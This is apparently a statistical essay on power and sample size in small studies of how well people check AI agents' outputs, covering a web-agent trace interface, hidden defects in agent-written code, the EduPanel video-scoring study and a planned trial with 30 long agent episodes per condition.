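
If the 48 judgements per condition were independent, the minimum detectable effect would be about 20 points from a baseline of 72.9%. The new interface would have had to raise accuracy to 93%. Detecting the gain that actually appeared requires

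n = 7.84 × (0.729 × 0.271 + 0.771 × 0.229) / 0.0417²

or about 1,700 judgements per condition. At four judgements per person, that means more than 420 people. The study had about 8% power to detect a gain of this size, which is also the smaller of the two estimates for showing evidence to fact-checkers.

Having the same people use both interfaces helps only a little. The width of the published accuracy interval implies a correlation of about 0.26 between a person's two scores, which corresponds to about 0.08 between single judgements by the same person. *A study of confidence intervals for Cohen's dp in within-subject designs* (Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier, 2021) gives a value close to the 0.26, 0.2, as typical of repeated measurements in simple cognitive tasks.

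With the same twelve people in both conditions, the design effect is 1 − 0.08, or 0.92, and the 48 judgements carried as much information as 52 independent ones. With a separate group of twelve for each interface, the design effect would have been 1 + 3 × 0.08, or 1.24, and the 48 judgements would have been equivalent to 39 independent ones. Even with the same people in both conditions, detecting a 4-point gain would take about 1,550 judgements per condition, from nearly 390 people.

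With twelve people, a paired t-test also requires a threshold of 2.20 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. This cancels the reduction and leaves the minimum detectable effect slightly above 20 points.

### "No meaningful effect on accuracy"

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new interface had "no meaningful effect on accuracy". This reasonably describes the estimate, which is just below the conventional threshold for a small effect. But the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point loss, which would be a good reason to abandon the interface, to a 22-point gain, about twice the gain in the best-known debate experiments. The range may be even wider, because Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier later found that their own method for paired designs, the one cited for these intervals, can produce intervals that contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

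The uncertainty is greater for wrong answers, which matter most for oversight. Participants caught the same number with each interface, but the interval around that difference is about ±28 percentage points. The study would have had 80% power only if an interface raised the share of errors caught from 54% to at least 88%. It also used only four different wrong answers, so the result could depend heavily on which four the researchers chose.

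Participants also had a browser, which may have made a real benefit harder to detect. Many did the task themselves, and the researchers suspect this narrowed the difference between the two conditions. Several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life, where the display might matter more.

### Faster and more confident

The researchers are less cautious about time, saying that the new design "reduced the time participants spent finding errors". Participants were 41 seconds faster on average, with a 95% interval from about 91 seconds faster to 9 seconds slower. Like the interval for accuracy, this one includes zero, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence for a time saving is stronger than that for a gain in accuracy, but still inconclusive.

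Across all 48 judgements per interface, the average saving was only 12 seconds. The published intervals for overall time and confidence appear to be mistaken. They are 3.2 and 3.7 units of g wide, but with twelve people the cited method cannot give intervals wider than about 2.4 units for effects of this size. Recalculating from the published averages, with judgements treated as independent, gives an interval from 42 seconds faster to 19 seconds slower for time, and from −0.2 to +1.1 points for confidence.

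The most worrying finding is that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 rather than 3.6. The interval for this effect, 0.01 to 1.88, is the only one of the nine reported that excludes zero. An ordinary t-test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine results were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

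This comparison also uses only the 11 judgements per interface that participants got wrong, so the two groups may contain different people and different questions. Including all 24 judgements of wrong answers avoids this problem. Average confidence then rises from 3.6 to 4.5, and the interval for the rise is about 0 to 1.8 points. On correct answers, average confidence hardly changes (4.8 and 4.7).

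With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6). With the new interface, they were about equally confident either way (4.7 and 4.8). If this pattern is real, an organisation using the new interface could no longer use reviewers' confidence to decide which answers need a second check. The pattern was found only by looking through the results afterwards, so a new study is needed to confirm it.

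A similar experiment offers some independent support. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, and asked them to submit the correct answer within five minutes. Their interface reopened the web pages behind the agent's answer, restored the search filters and highlighted the evidence. Participants finished about 45 seconds sooner with it than with source links (p < .001), and their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 (p < .001).

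Accuracy in that experiment rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, which was not significant (p = .29). With 56 judgements per condition, the minimum detectable effect was about 19 percentage points, and detecting the observed gain would take more than 510 judgements per condition. For time, a standard error of 9.5 seconds gives a minimum detectable effect of 27 seconds. The study could therefore show that people became faster and more confident, but it was too small to show whether they became more accurate.

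Zhang and colleagues say that reliance on the displayed evidence did not lower overall accuracy, but the interval runs from about −8 to +22 points. Pooling the two experiments, which tested different interfaces, gives an average gain of about 6 points with an interval from −6 to +17, so the direction of the effect is still uncertain.

### Intervals in place of significance tests

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues knew their study had low power and chose not to report significance tests. They gave effect sizes and intervals because these "show magnitude and do not rely on sample size". They cite Dragicevic's *Fair Statistical Communication in HCI* (human–computer interaction) (2016) for this choice.

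Dragicevic argues that p-values leave out information people need to make decisions. He imagines studies of four weight-loss pills. The pill with the smallest p-value, .0003, produces much less weight loss than the others, so a buyer should rank it last. Two other pills have nearly identical results, but one has a p-value of .048 and the other .056, so a cut-off at .05 labels only the first effective.

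P-values also vary greatly from one repeat of an experiment to the next. If a study gives p = .05, an exact repeat has a 20% chance of giving a value below .00008 or above .44. A high p-value can also come from either a precise estimate near zero or a very imprecise estimate, and an interval shows which.

These are good reasons to publish intervals. Without the intervals, nobody could tell how little the twelve-person study establishes about accuracy. Publishing them was not yet standard in 2019, when Besançon and Dragicevic examined nine years of papers from CHI, a major conference in the field, for *The Continued Prevalence of Dichotomous Inferences at CHI*. They concluded that calls to abandon yes-or-no verdicts had not influenced the conference.

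But the claim about sample size holds only for g. A larger sample does not systematically increase g, whereas it does lower the p-value if there is a real effect. The interval depends on sample size just as a significance test does. Dragicevic acknowledges this and warns that intervals from experiments with low power can be too wide to support any useful conclusion. The researchers would have needed about 140 participants to narrow the accuracy interval from ±17 points to ±5.

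Leaving out p-values does not prevent yes-or-no verdicts either. The researchers treat a g of 0.18 as no meaningful effect and a g of −0.65 as a real time saving, although both intervals include zero. In effect, they replaced a cut-off for p-values with a cut-off for estimates, which is less reliable in a small sample because it ignores the uncertainty. Dragicevic would say that the interface may have saved time and that its effect on accuracy is unknown.

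### What twelve people are enough for

A small study is much more useful for finding out how reviewers go wrong than for measuring how often they do. If one reviewer in five makes a certain kind of mistake, the chance that at least one of twelve people makes it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A researcher who watches them work and asks for their reasons will probably notice it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues learned a good deal this way, partly from two earlier studies of twelve people each. In the first, participants used the agent to calculate savings on aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

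In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong, and a summary of the plan can hide that mistake. In the main experiment, participants often checked parts where an error would be easy to see, such as arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. Several also wanted to know what the agent had not looked at, which a record of its actions does not show.

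These observations are useful even without a precise estimate. Someone designing a review process can make guessed values conspicuous or ask reviewers to check the sources before the arithmetic. But the observations do not show how common each mistake is. Nine of the twelve participants in the main experiment mentioned checking calculations, and the 95% Wilson interval for that share is 47% to 91%.

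Small studies are also a risky way to choose between designs. The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants caught 15 of 23 wrong answers with the list of requirements and assumptions, and 9 of 23 with a flowchart. The interval for that 26-point difference runs from about −2 to +54 points. Each display also came with different questions. The researchers built the new interface around the list partly because it had scored best. In the main experiment, which used a newer model and mostly different questions, people caught no more errors with that interface than with the ordinary trace.

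## Thirty-six programmers looking for hidden defects in an agent's code

An error in an agent's code is easy to notice when a test fails and much harder when every test passes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) deliberately created both situations in *Looks Fine to Me*. When the tests passed, participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. The study had three times as many people as the web-agent interface experiment, but most of its comparisons use a few dozen tasks or fewer.

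The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run supplied checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

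The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. For example, one function was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes.

The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. The order of the kinds varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions.

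### From 214 tasks to 71

Thirty-six programmers did six tasks each, and 214 of the 216 tasks had usable outcomes. In 72 of these, the code was correct, so there was nothing to catch. In another 71, the checks had already caught the problem. Only the remaining 71 measure whether a person caught a problem the checks had missed. The success rate on those was 39.4%, with a 95% interval from 29% to 51%.

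The other 143 tasks were still useful, because people who know that every task has a hidden defect will search harder than they would at work. But as with the fact-checker's wrong verdicts, a study needs enough defective tasks, however many tasks it has in total. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of defects fixed takes 95 tasks with hidden defects per condition. That means 285 tasks per condition if one in three has a hidden defect, and 950 if one in ten does.

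Medical researchers face the same problem with rare diseases. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) gives tables showing that the rarer the disease, the larger the total sample needed to estimate a test's detection rate. This adjustment is easy to forget. Topcu, Subaşı and Saydın planned for 278 patients in *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* (2026), but later realised that they had applied the formula to all patients instead of only those with lesions. The correct total was about 784. They had enrolled 300, of whom 74 had lesions, so their main interval was about ±8 points instead of the intended ±5.

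Planting defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, guarantees that there are some to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a planned check on naturally occurring errors, but the check had nothing to test because the AI model made no such errors in 140 briefs. However, people may catch planted defects more easily than natural ones.

### Four comparisons within the 71 tasks

| Comparison | Hidden defects fixed | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | MDE | Status |
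|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round against first | 18 of 35, 10 of 36 | 24 points | +2 to +46 | 31 points | no stated prediction |
| After a visible failure against before | 14 of 35, 14 of 36 | 1 point | −22 to +24 | 31 points | planned |
| Directly after a visible failure against one correct task later | 12 of 24, 1 of 11 | 41 points | +7 to +61 | 39 points | exploratory |
| Advanced programmers against beginners | 57%, 17% | 40 points | +3 to +65 | 47 points | exploratory |

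The intervals and MDEs treat tasks as independent, although each person contributed two. Dissanayake and colleagues mention no preregistration, so "planned" here means only that they designed the study to make the comparison. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, separated planned from exploratory results more clearly. They had registered a prediction that written comments would help 86 programmers judge AI-generated checks on code, but the results did not support it. Their main result, that programmers recognised 74% of correct checks but only 49% of incorrect ones, was something they noticed during early analysis and labelled as more exploratory.

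#### Improvement in the second round

The improvement between rounds is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Sixteen participants fixed exactly one of their two hidden defects. The published totals imply that 12 of them fixed the one in the second round and 4 fixed the one in the first. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers' model, which also accounts for which task each person had, gives p = .009.

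The study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. By the second round, every participant had practised with the interface and seen results showing that code which passed the checks could still be wrong. One of them said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The study also doesn't show that people would stay suspicious in ordinary work, where most passing code may be fine.

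#### Before and after a visible failure

The researchers expected a failed check to make people more careful with the agent's next pieces of code. The success rates were almost identical before and after a visible failure (38.9% and 40%), but this is weak evidence of no effect. The interval includes a 20-point change in either direction, and the study would have had 80% power only if a visible failure raised the success rate to about 70%.

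Participants also repeated their task order in the second round, so by then even the "before" group, who met the hidden defect first, had seen a visible failure in round one. For some of them, that failure was the last task before the break and the hidden defect was the first task after it. The first round alone gives a cleaner comparison, but it has only 18 hidden-defect tasks in each group, and its MDE is over 40 points.

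#### One correct task in between

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how soon the hidden defect followed the visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A permutation test, which reassigns whole participants to the two groups in every possible way, gives p = .046. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people alert and that a single success may relax them again.

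They had expected the strongest effect on the very next task, so the idea was not entirely an afterthought. But they describe this comparison as exploratory and the evidence as suggestive, and the second group had six people. If the true gap were 20 points, the comparison would have about 21% power, and statistically significant estimates would exaggerate the gap by a factor of 2.2 on average.

In groups this small, one defect can change the result considerably. The published counts disagree by one, since 12 and 1 add up to 13, but 40% of 35 is 14. A secondary analysis, Fisher's exact test on the individual tasks, has a published p-value of .023, which fits 13 of 24 rather than 12. With 12 of 24 the p-value is .027, so this discrepancy matters little. But if the six people in the second group had fixed two defects instead of one, the same test would have given .14.

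The 9% success rate is also lower than the explanation predicts. If the alertness only wore off, people should return to 39%, the rate among those who had not yet seen a failure in that round. Perhaps a correct task after a failure reassures people too much. The low figure could also be due to which six people were in that group, or which tasks they had.

#### Skill

Success rose with self-rated skill, from 16.7% among six beginners to 39.1% among 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% among seven advanced ones (p = .041 for the trend). The direction is plausible, but the beginner and advanced groups are too small to give a reliable estimate of the gap between them.

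Finding out whether a visible failure helps skilled programmers more than beginners would be harder still. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic. When a study is split into two equal halves, the difference between their estimated effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect therefore takes 4², or 16, times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, and detecting one equally large takes four times the sample. With an MDE of 31 points for the effect of a visible failure, the MDE for a difference between two halves of this study would be around 60 points, and more with groups as unequal as these.

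### Six defects of very different difficulty

| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Waitlist | keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
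| Tags | treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

With about 12 attempts per task, some of this variation is luck. The 95% interval is 1% to 35% for Conflicts and 47% to 91% for Billing, so the two almost certainly differ, though perhaps by less than the observed 67 points. Removing the variation expected from chance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 19 points between tasks. The researchers had not seen these differences in their pilot.

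Suppose a warning has no effect, but everyone who receives it works on Billing and everyone who doesn't works on Conflicts. The warning will then appear to raise success from 8% to 75%. Adding participants makes this false result more convincing, because the interval narrows around the difference in difficulty.

Adding tasks to each condition reduces the problem only slowly. If each condition has three different tasks, drawn from a pool as varied as this one, the difference in average difficulty between two conditions has a standard deviation of 19 × √(2/3), or about 15 points. That is larger than the 12-point standard error from having 35 or 36 attempts on each side of the main comparisons. *Power contours* (2019) makes the general point that variation between test items limits a study's power even with infinitely many participants.

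Researchers often overlook this source of noise. The brain-imaging paper *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that few people would trust a comparison of five highly variable subjects with five others, yet many researchers do the equivalent with the pictures or words they show. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) write in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most power formulas don't cover experiments that sample both people and items. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments that measure reaction times to words, for example 40 people responding to 40 words each.

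Dissanayake and colleagues varied which set of tasks came first, so differences between the sets should not explain the improvement in the second round. The sets were also about equally hard, as programmers fixed 14 of 36 defects in one and 14 of 35 in the other. The statistical models for the two rounds included the task as a predictor.

These precautions work less well for the comparisons by order. The researchers acknowledge that different tasks appeared at different positions, so the overall before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a visible failure from the effect of the task. The published counts suggest that each set had a fixed order, with Conflicts and Tags first and Equipment and Waitlist last. In that case, the hidden defect in Conflicts, which only one person fixed, always came before the visible failure in its round. The similar rates of 38.9% and 40% could therefore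 hide a real effect in either direction.

To account for task difficulty in the comparison of 12 of 24 with 1 of 11, the researchers subtracted each task's average success rate from its results and tested the remainder. The gap remained significant (p = .020). Averages from 12 attempts are rough, and they partly contain the effect under study. However, only Equipment and Waitlist occurred in both groups, and if the task order was fixed, the group with a correct task in between worked only on those two. Participants fixed nine of 23 defects in those tasks, so with a fixed order, people who had just seen a failure must have fixed eight of 12, while the others fixed one of 11. Difficulty can't explain a gap on the same two tasks, but differences between the people still could, since each side of that comparison would include only six people.

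An earlier code-review experiment, *First Come First Served* (2022), separated the effect of file order from that of defect difficulty. Every participant reviewed the same five files, two of which each contained a planted defect. For a random half of the participants, one of these two files came first and the other last, and for the rest they were swapped. Because each defect appeared in both positions, its difficulty could not favour either one.

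### More time on the defects that people fixed

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it (p < .001). This is the clearest difference in the study, and it is larger than the MDE for groups of 28 and 43 tasks, which is about 0.7 standard deviations. It remained strong in a model that accounted for the round, the task's position and repeated measurements of the same person.

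Finding a defect adds time to a task because the person then has to correct the code and test it again, whereas someone who notices nothing hands in the work. The 10.8 minutes therefore include repair work that the 5.8 minutes do not, and the averages would differ even if everyone had spent equally long looking. The difference does not by itself show that reviewers should spend longer on each task.

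Suspicion or skill could also increase both time and success. Telling a less suspicious or less skilled participant to stay for ten minutes would not make them suspect a trap or think of an unusual case. The averages by task don't support a simple effect of time either. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on Conflicts, where almost all missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on Billing, where most fixed it.

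Participants' actions suggest that the choice of check mattered more than the amount of checking. They went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own code. More time on such checks would probably have achieved little. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant. They seldom seemed to realise that they needed to do more. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

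Other studies show that such associations with time are unreliable. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right in 74.1% of their slower judgements and 67.3% of their faster ones. The researchers treat this as a reason to test measures that slow people down, not as proof that such measures work. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), accuracy was instead 2.2 points lower for every extra ten seconds people spent on an image.

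In an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who correctly rejected a faulty check took 123 seconds on average, against 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Adding comments to the checks lengthened reviews from about 94 seconds to between 105 and 115, but did not improve accuracy. The comments also gave programmers more to read, so this result does not isolate the effect of time, but it does show that longer reviews are not necessarily more accurate.

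Experiments that impose a time limit give stronger evidence about cause. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes one experiment in which testers under time pressure found fewer defects (p < .001) and another, on reviewing requirements, in which the drop was not significant (p = .342). Reducing the time available can therefore worsen performance, at least in some tasks, but this does not show that people who already choose when to stop would benefit from more time.

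To find that out, researchers have to assign the time themselves. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an experiment on decisions with AI advice, one group had 10 or 25 seconds for each decision, chosen at random. A version for code review could randomly assign people a minimum of five or ten minutes before handing in their work. It would count only whether they had noticed the defect by then, so that repair time would not affect the result.

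## Twelve experts scoring teaching videos with an AI judge's help

A score on a scale records how far off a reviewer was, unlike a right-or-wrong verdict, so a study that uses scores might detect a small gain with few people. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report such a gain from twelve experts, with a 95% interval far from zero. The interval is narrow mainly because the experts rated everything twice. The gain is smaller when the AI has no influence on the reference scores.

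### The task and the reference scores

EduPanel is an AI system that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the pace suits the intended student. The study used twelve videos, three on each of four school or university topics. Each came with a course description and a student profile. For a video on cell division, the student was a seventh-grader who knew that living things are made of cells but had no vocabulary for chromosomes.

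The twelve experts came from universities in Taiwan and had all taught before. They first scored every video without help. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons for each dimension, rated how much they agreed with it, and could change their own score. The instructions included a warning that the AI could be wrong.

Twelve videos scored on ten dimensions make 120 cells. The researchers secretly replaced the AI's score in 34 cells to see whether the experts would notice mistakes. The main comparison uses the other 86, which gives 1,032 scores from the twelve experts in each round.

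Because visual design and pacing have no answer key, one researcher set a reference score for each cell after reading the experts' first-round scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. An expert's error is the distance between their score and this reference. The average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, an improvement of 0.14 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.19). Eight of the twelve experts improved, and none became clearly worse.

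### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval extends about 0.045 points either way, so the standard error is about 0.023 and the minimum detectable effect about 0.06 points. A five-point scale could not achieve this by itself. For two independent groups with n scores each, the MDE of an average score is roughly

2.80 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, the same unit as Hedges' g. A t-test needs slightly more in small samples:

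| Independent scores per condition | MDE | Smallest estimate that would be significant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 standard deviations | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.74 standard deviations | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.57 standard deviations | 0.40 |

Berry College's *Statistical Power of the t Test for Two Independent Samples* (2017) gives matching figures, such as 81% power to detect a difference of 0.75 standard deviations with 30 per group. The last column is the critical effect size. If effects that large are unrealistic, *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter, advises researchers to focus on the estimate and its interval instead of the p-value.

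To convert these figures into points, we need the standard deviation of the experts' errors, which Dong and colleagues do not report. If the experts' scores follow a normal curve around the reference, an average error of 0.87 implies that the size of the errors has a standard deviation of about 0.66. The improvement of 0.14 is then about 0.21 standard deviations, and an experiment with separate groups would need about 350 independent scores per group to detect it. With 30 scores per group, the average error would have to fall by about half a point, from 0.87 to below 0.4.

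The rest of the precision comes from comparing each expert with their own earlier score for the same cell, which cancels differences between experts and between cells. Most scores also did not change. Where the AI was within one point of the reference, the experts revised only 17% of their scores. Each unrevised score contributes a difference of zero and adds no noise. The average improvement of 0.14 therefore comes from about one score in six moving most of a point closer to the reference.

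Without this pairing, a study with twelve experts per group could not have detected a gain much smaller than the one observed. In the first round, individual experts' average errors against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.13 between experts. Two separate groups of twelve would therefore have an MDE of about 0.15 points, even if every expert scored all the cells.

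The published interval is probably somewhat too narrow. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the twelve videos while keeping the same twelve experts, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty from which experts took part. They acknowledge that twelve videos are too few for this method to be reliable. As a check, they removed each video in turn, and the improvement stayed between 0.13 and 0.16, so it didn't depend on any single video.

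The revisions may also have been heavily clustered. Dong and colleagues say that they fell in only 19% of the 80 cells where the AI was close to the reference, or about 15 cells. Twelve experts would give 180 scores in 15 cells, and revising 17% of all the scores in the 80 cells would mean 163 revisions. Nearly every expert would have had to revise nearly all of those 15 cells, which is hard to reconcile with four experts showing no clear improvement. One of the percentages may be wrong. If both are right, the result depends on about 15 cells, and 1,032 is a very misleading sample size.

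### More accurate, or closer to the AI

No group of experts scored the videos twice without the AI's help, so practice or further thought could explain some of the improvement. Dong and colleagues accept that their result is an association and does not show that the AI caused the improvement.

The experts' response to the planted errors hints that a second look had some effect. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was deliberately wrong, slightly more than where it was about right. Only 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. The experts were not just copying the AI's scores, but those scores can't fully explain their revisions either.

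The reference score is a harder problem, because the researcher who set it had read the AI's comments. Suppose the correct score for a cell is 2, an expert gives 2 and the AI gives 4. If the AI's comments lead the researcher to set the reference score at 3 and the expert to move to 3, the expert's measured error falls from 1 to 0 while the true error rises from 0 to 1.

The researchers checked for this by building four other references from the experts' first-round scores alone:

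| Reference score | Error without AI | Error with AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the researcher, who saw the AI's comments | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Experts' average, rounded | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Average without the highest and lowest score | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Experts' middle score | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Experts' most common score | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The improvement remains in every row but is one-third to two-thirds smaller. These smaller gains have no published intervals. If their margins are also about 0.045, the interval for the smallest gain only just excludes zero.

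The AI's own results also suggest that the researcher's reference leans towards Gemini. The Gemini version's average error was 0.55 against the reference but 0.85 against the AI-free consensus, which is about as good as a typical expert. When the team ran the same system on a GPT model from OpenAI, the error was almost the same against the consensus, at 0.87, but rose to 1.00 against the reference. Measured against the reference, then, the Gemini version looks almost twice as accurate as the GPT version, and the researcher had presumably read the Gemini version's comments. Some of this gap could come from Gemini's scores being more accurate, but the simplest explanation is that the reference leans towards them. The reference is not a copy of Gemini's scores, since the two differ in 47% of cells.

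The AI-free references are biased in the other direction, because they count the experts' shared mistakes as correct. One video on cell division said that DNA replicates during the first stage of meiosis, when it actually replicates before meiosis begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI caught the mistake. An expert who then lowered their score for factual accuracy would have become more accurate, but their error measured against an AI-free reference would have grown. Those references also favour the first round because they consist of first-round scores.

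Dong and colleagues also reply that the experts agreed with each other more in the second round, a result that does not depend on any reference. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.38 to 0.50 (interval for the rise 0.06 to 0.17). Dong and colleagues consider this independent evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently.

Agreement is good evidence of consistency but weak evidence of accuracy, since shared advice also makes people's mistakes more alike. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) say that such advice "inherently increases" agreement. Their experiment had the control group that EduPanel lacks. In it, 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, and only some of them saw labels suggested by an AI.

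The overlap between the workers' majority labels and GPT-4's rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key for GPT-4, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its answers had not changed. The same kind of bias is probably smaller in EduPanel, because online workers on a subjective task may be easier to sway than experienced teachers, and the EduPanel teachers left most of their scores unchanged.

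The experts' scores probably improved a little, by between 0.05 and 0.14 points, but how much of that came from the AI is unknown. Having a researcher set the reference without seeing the AI's output would remove one of the two doubts with almost no extra work, and adding a group that scores twice without help would remove the other.

### Cutting a score into pass or fail

Researchers sometimes collect a score and then report only the share of cases above a pass mark. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) calculates how much statistical power this loses in medical trials. If the scores in two groups follow normal curves with the same spread and their averages are half a standard deviation apart, a study comparing the averages needs 84 people per group for 90% power.

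If the pass mark is halfway between the two averages, it is a quarter of a standard deviation below the better group's average and the same distance above the other's, so 59.9% of the better group and 40.1% of the other pass. Detecting that difference takes 133 people per group, 58% more than comparing the average scores. The midpoint is the best place for the mark because it requires the fewest people. With the mark two standard deviations above the midpoint, only 4.0% and 1.2% pass, and the study needs 689 people per group.

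The loss occurs because everyone on the same side of the pass mark is treated as identical, however far apart their scores are. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) equate splitting at the median with discarding a third of the data. The loss can be quite small with four or five categories, so a scale from 1 to 5 keeps most of the information. Altman and Royston also warn against trying several pass marks and reporting the most convincing result, which exaggerates the effect and often produces false positives.

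A pass mark is still the right outcome when a decision depends on it. Snapinn and Jiang give the example of a test result that determines whether a patient goes into hospital. If a company releases any code that scores at least 3, help that moves a reviewer's score for a faulty program from 1 to 2 doesn't change whether the program is released. For such cases, Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, recommend a method that keeps pass or fail as the outcome but uses the underlying scores to estimate it more precisely. The gain in precision is equivalent to having a sample more than 30% larger.

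None of this helps when the outcome has only two possible values. For example, an agent either sent a customer's password to a stranger or did not, so asking reviewers to rate this from 1 to 5 mostly measures how sure they are.

### Averages and counts that hide a serious failure

Average error is a fair measure of oversight when quality comes in degrees and several small mistakes are about as bad as one large one. That is a reasonable assumption for pacing or the choice of examples, but not for factual errors. An expert who gives a badly wrong video 5 for accuracy instead of 1, but matches the reference on the other nine dimensions, has an average error of 0.4. This is far better than the assisted experts' 0.73, even though the expert missed the error that should have kept the video out of a classroom.

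Counting the defects that reviewers find has a similar weakness. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted defects in small programs and compared 24 reviews by professional developers working alone with 24 that started from a GPT-4 review. The assisted reviews listed 11.8 problems on average, significantly more than the 7.7 in unassisted reviews. But developers in both conditions found a median of 50% of the planted defects, and independent programmers rated those defects as more serious than the extra problems GPT-4 had raised.

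A possible reason is that developers tended to look where GPT-4 had pointed, and it had missed more than half of the planted defects. On average, they kept about seven of the problems it had listed, which leaves fewer than five that they found themselves. A current model would miss fewer defects, but reviewers who looked only where it pointed would still overlook the defects it missed.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review did not help with serious defects, but the small sample again limits what the study can show. In their statistical model, the effect on the chance of finding a planted defect was almost exactly zero, with a wide 95% interval. If the chance without the AI review is 50%, the interval for the chance with it runs from about 33% to 66%. The study could detect a rise of about four in the number of problems reported, but could easily have missed a gain or loss of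 15 points in the share of planted defects found.

Weighting defects by severity partly solves the problem. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, counts a critical defect as 4, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Eight low-severity defects therefore count as much as one critical defect, so a reviewer that misses a security hole can make up the difference with eight comments on variable names.

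If one kind of failure matters most, researchers have to measure it separately. The planted errors in EduPanel come closest to such a measurement. The experts objected to 44% of them and to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They objected to larger errors more often, but still only 55% of the time when the planted score was four points away from the AI's real one. These figures are much less certain than the estimate of average error, because EduPanel had only 26 valid planted errors. The margin around the 44% is about 6 percentage points if all 312 expert responses were independent, and about 19 if twelve responses to the same error carry no more information than one.

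## A planned trial with 30 long agent episodes per condition

Suppose a team has built an AI assistant that flags suspicious steps in an agent's record, and wants to know whether it helps experts judge long episodes. The team has 60 episodes and already knows which ones the agent completed correctly. Experts review 30 of them, chosen at random, with the assistant and the other 30 without it. Each episode goes to one expert, who decides whether the agent did the task correctly.

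As calculated earlier, a trial of this size would have 80% power only if the assistant raised accuracy from 60% to 90%. Only one of the main gains in the earlier experiments is nearly that large, and it came from comparing judges who saw a debate with judges who saw only the question and two answers. The trial would probably fail to detect any of the others.

### Sixty reviews at four hours each

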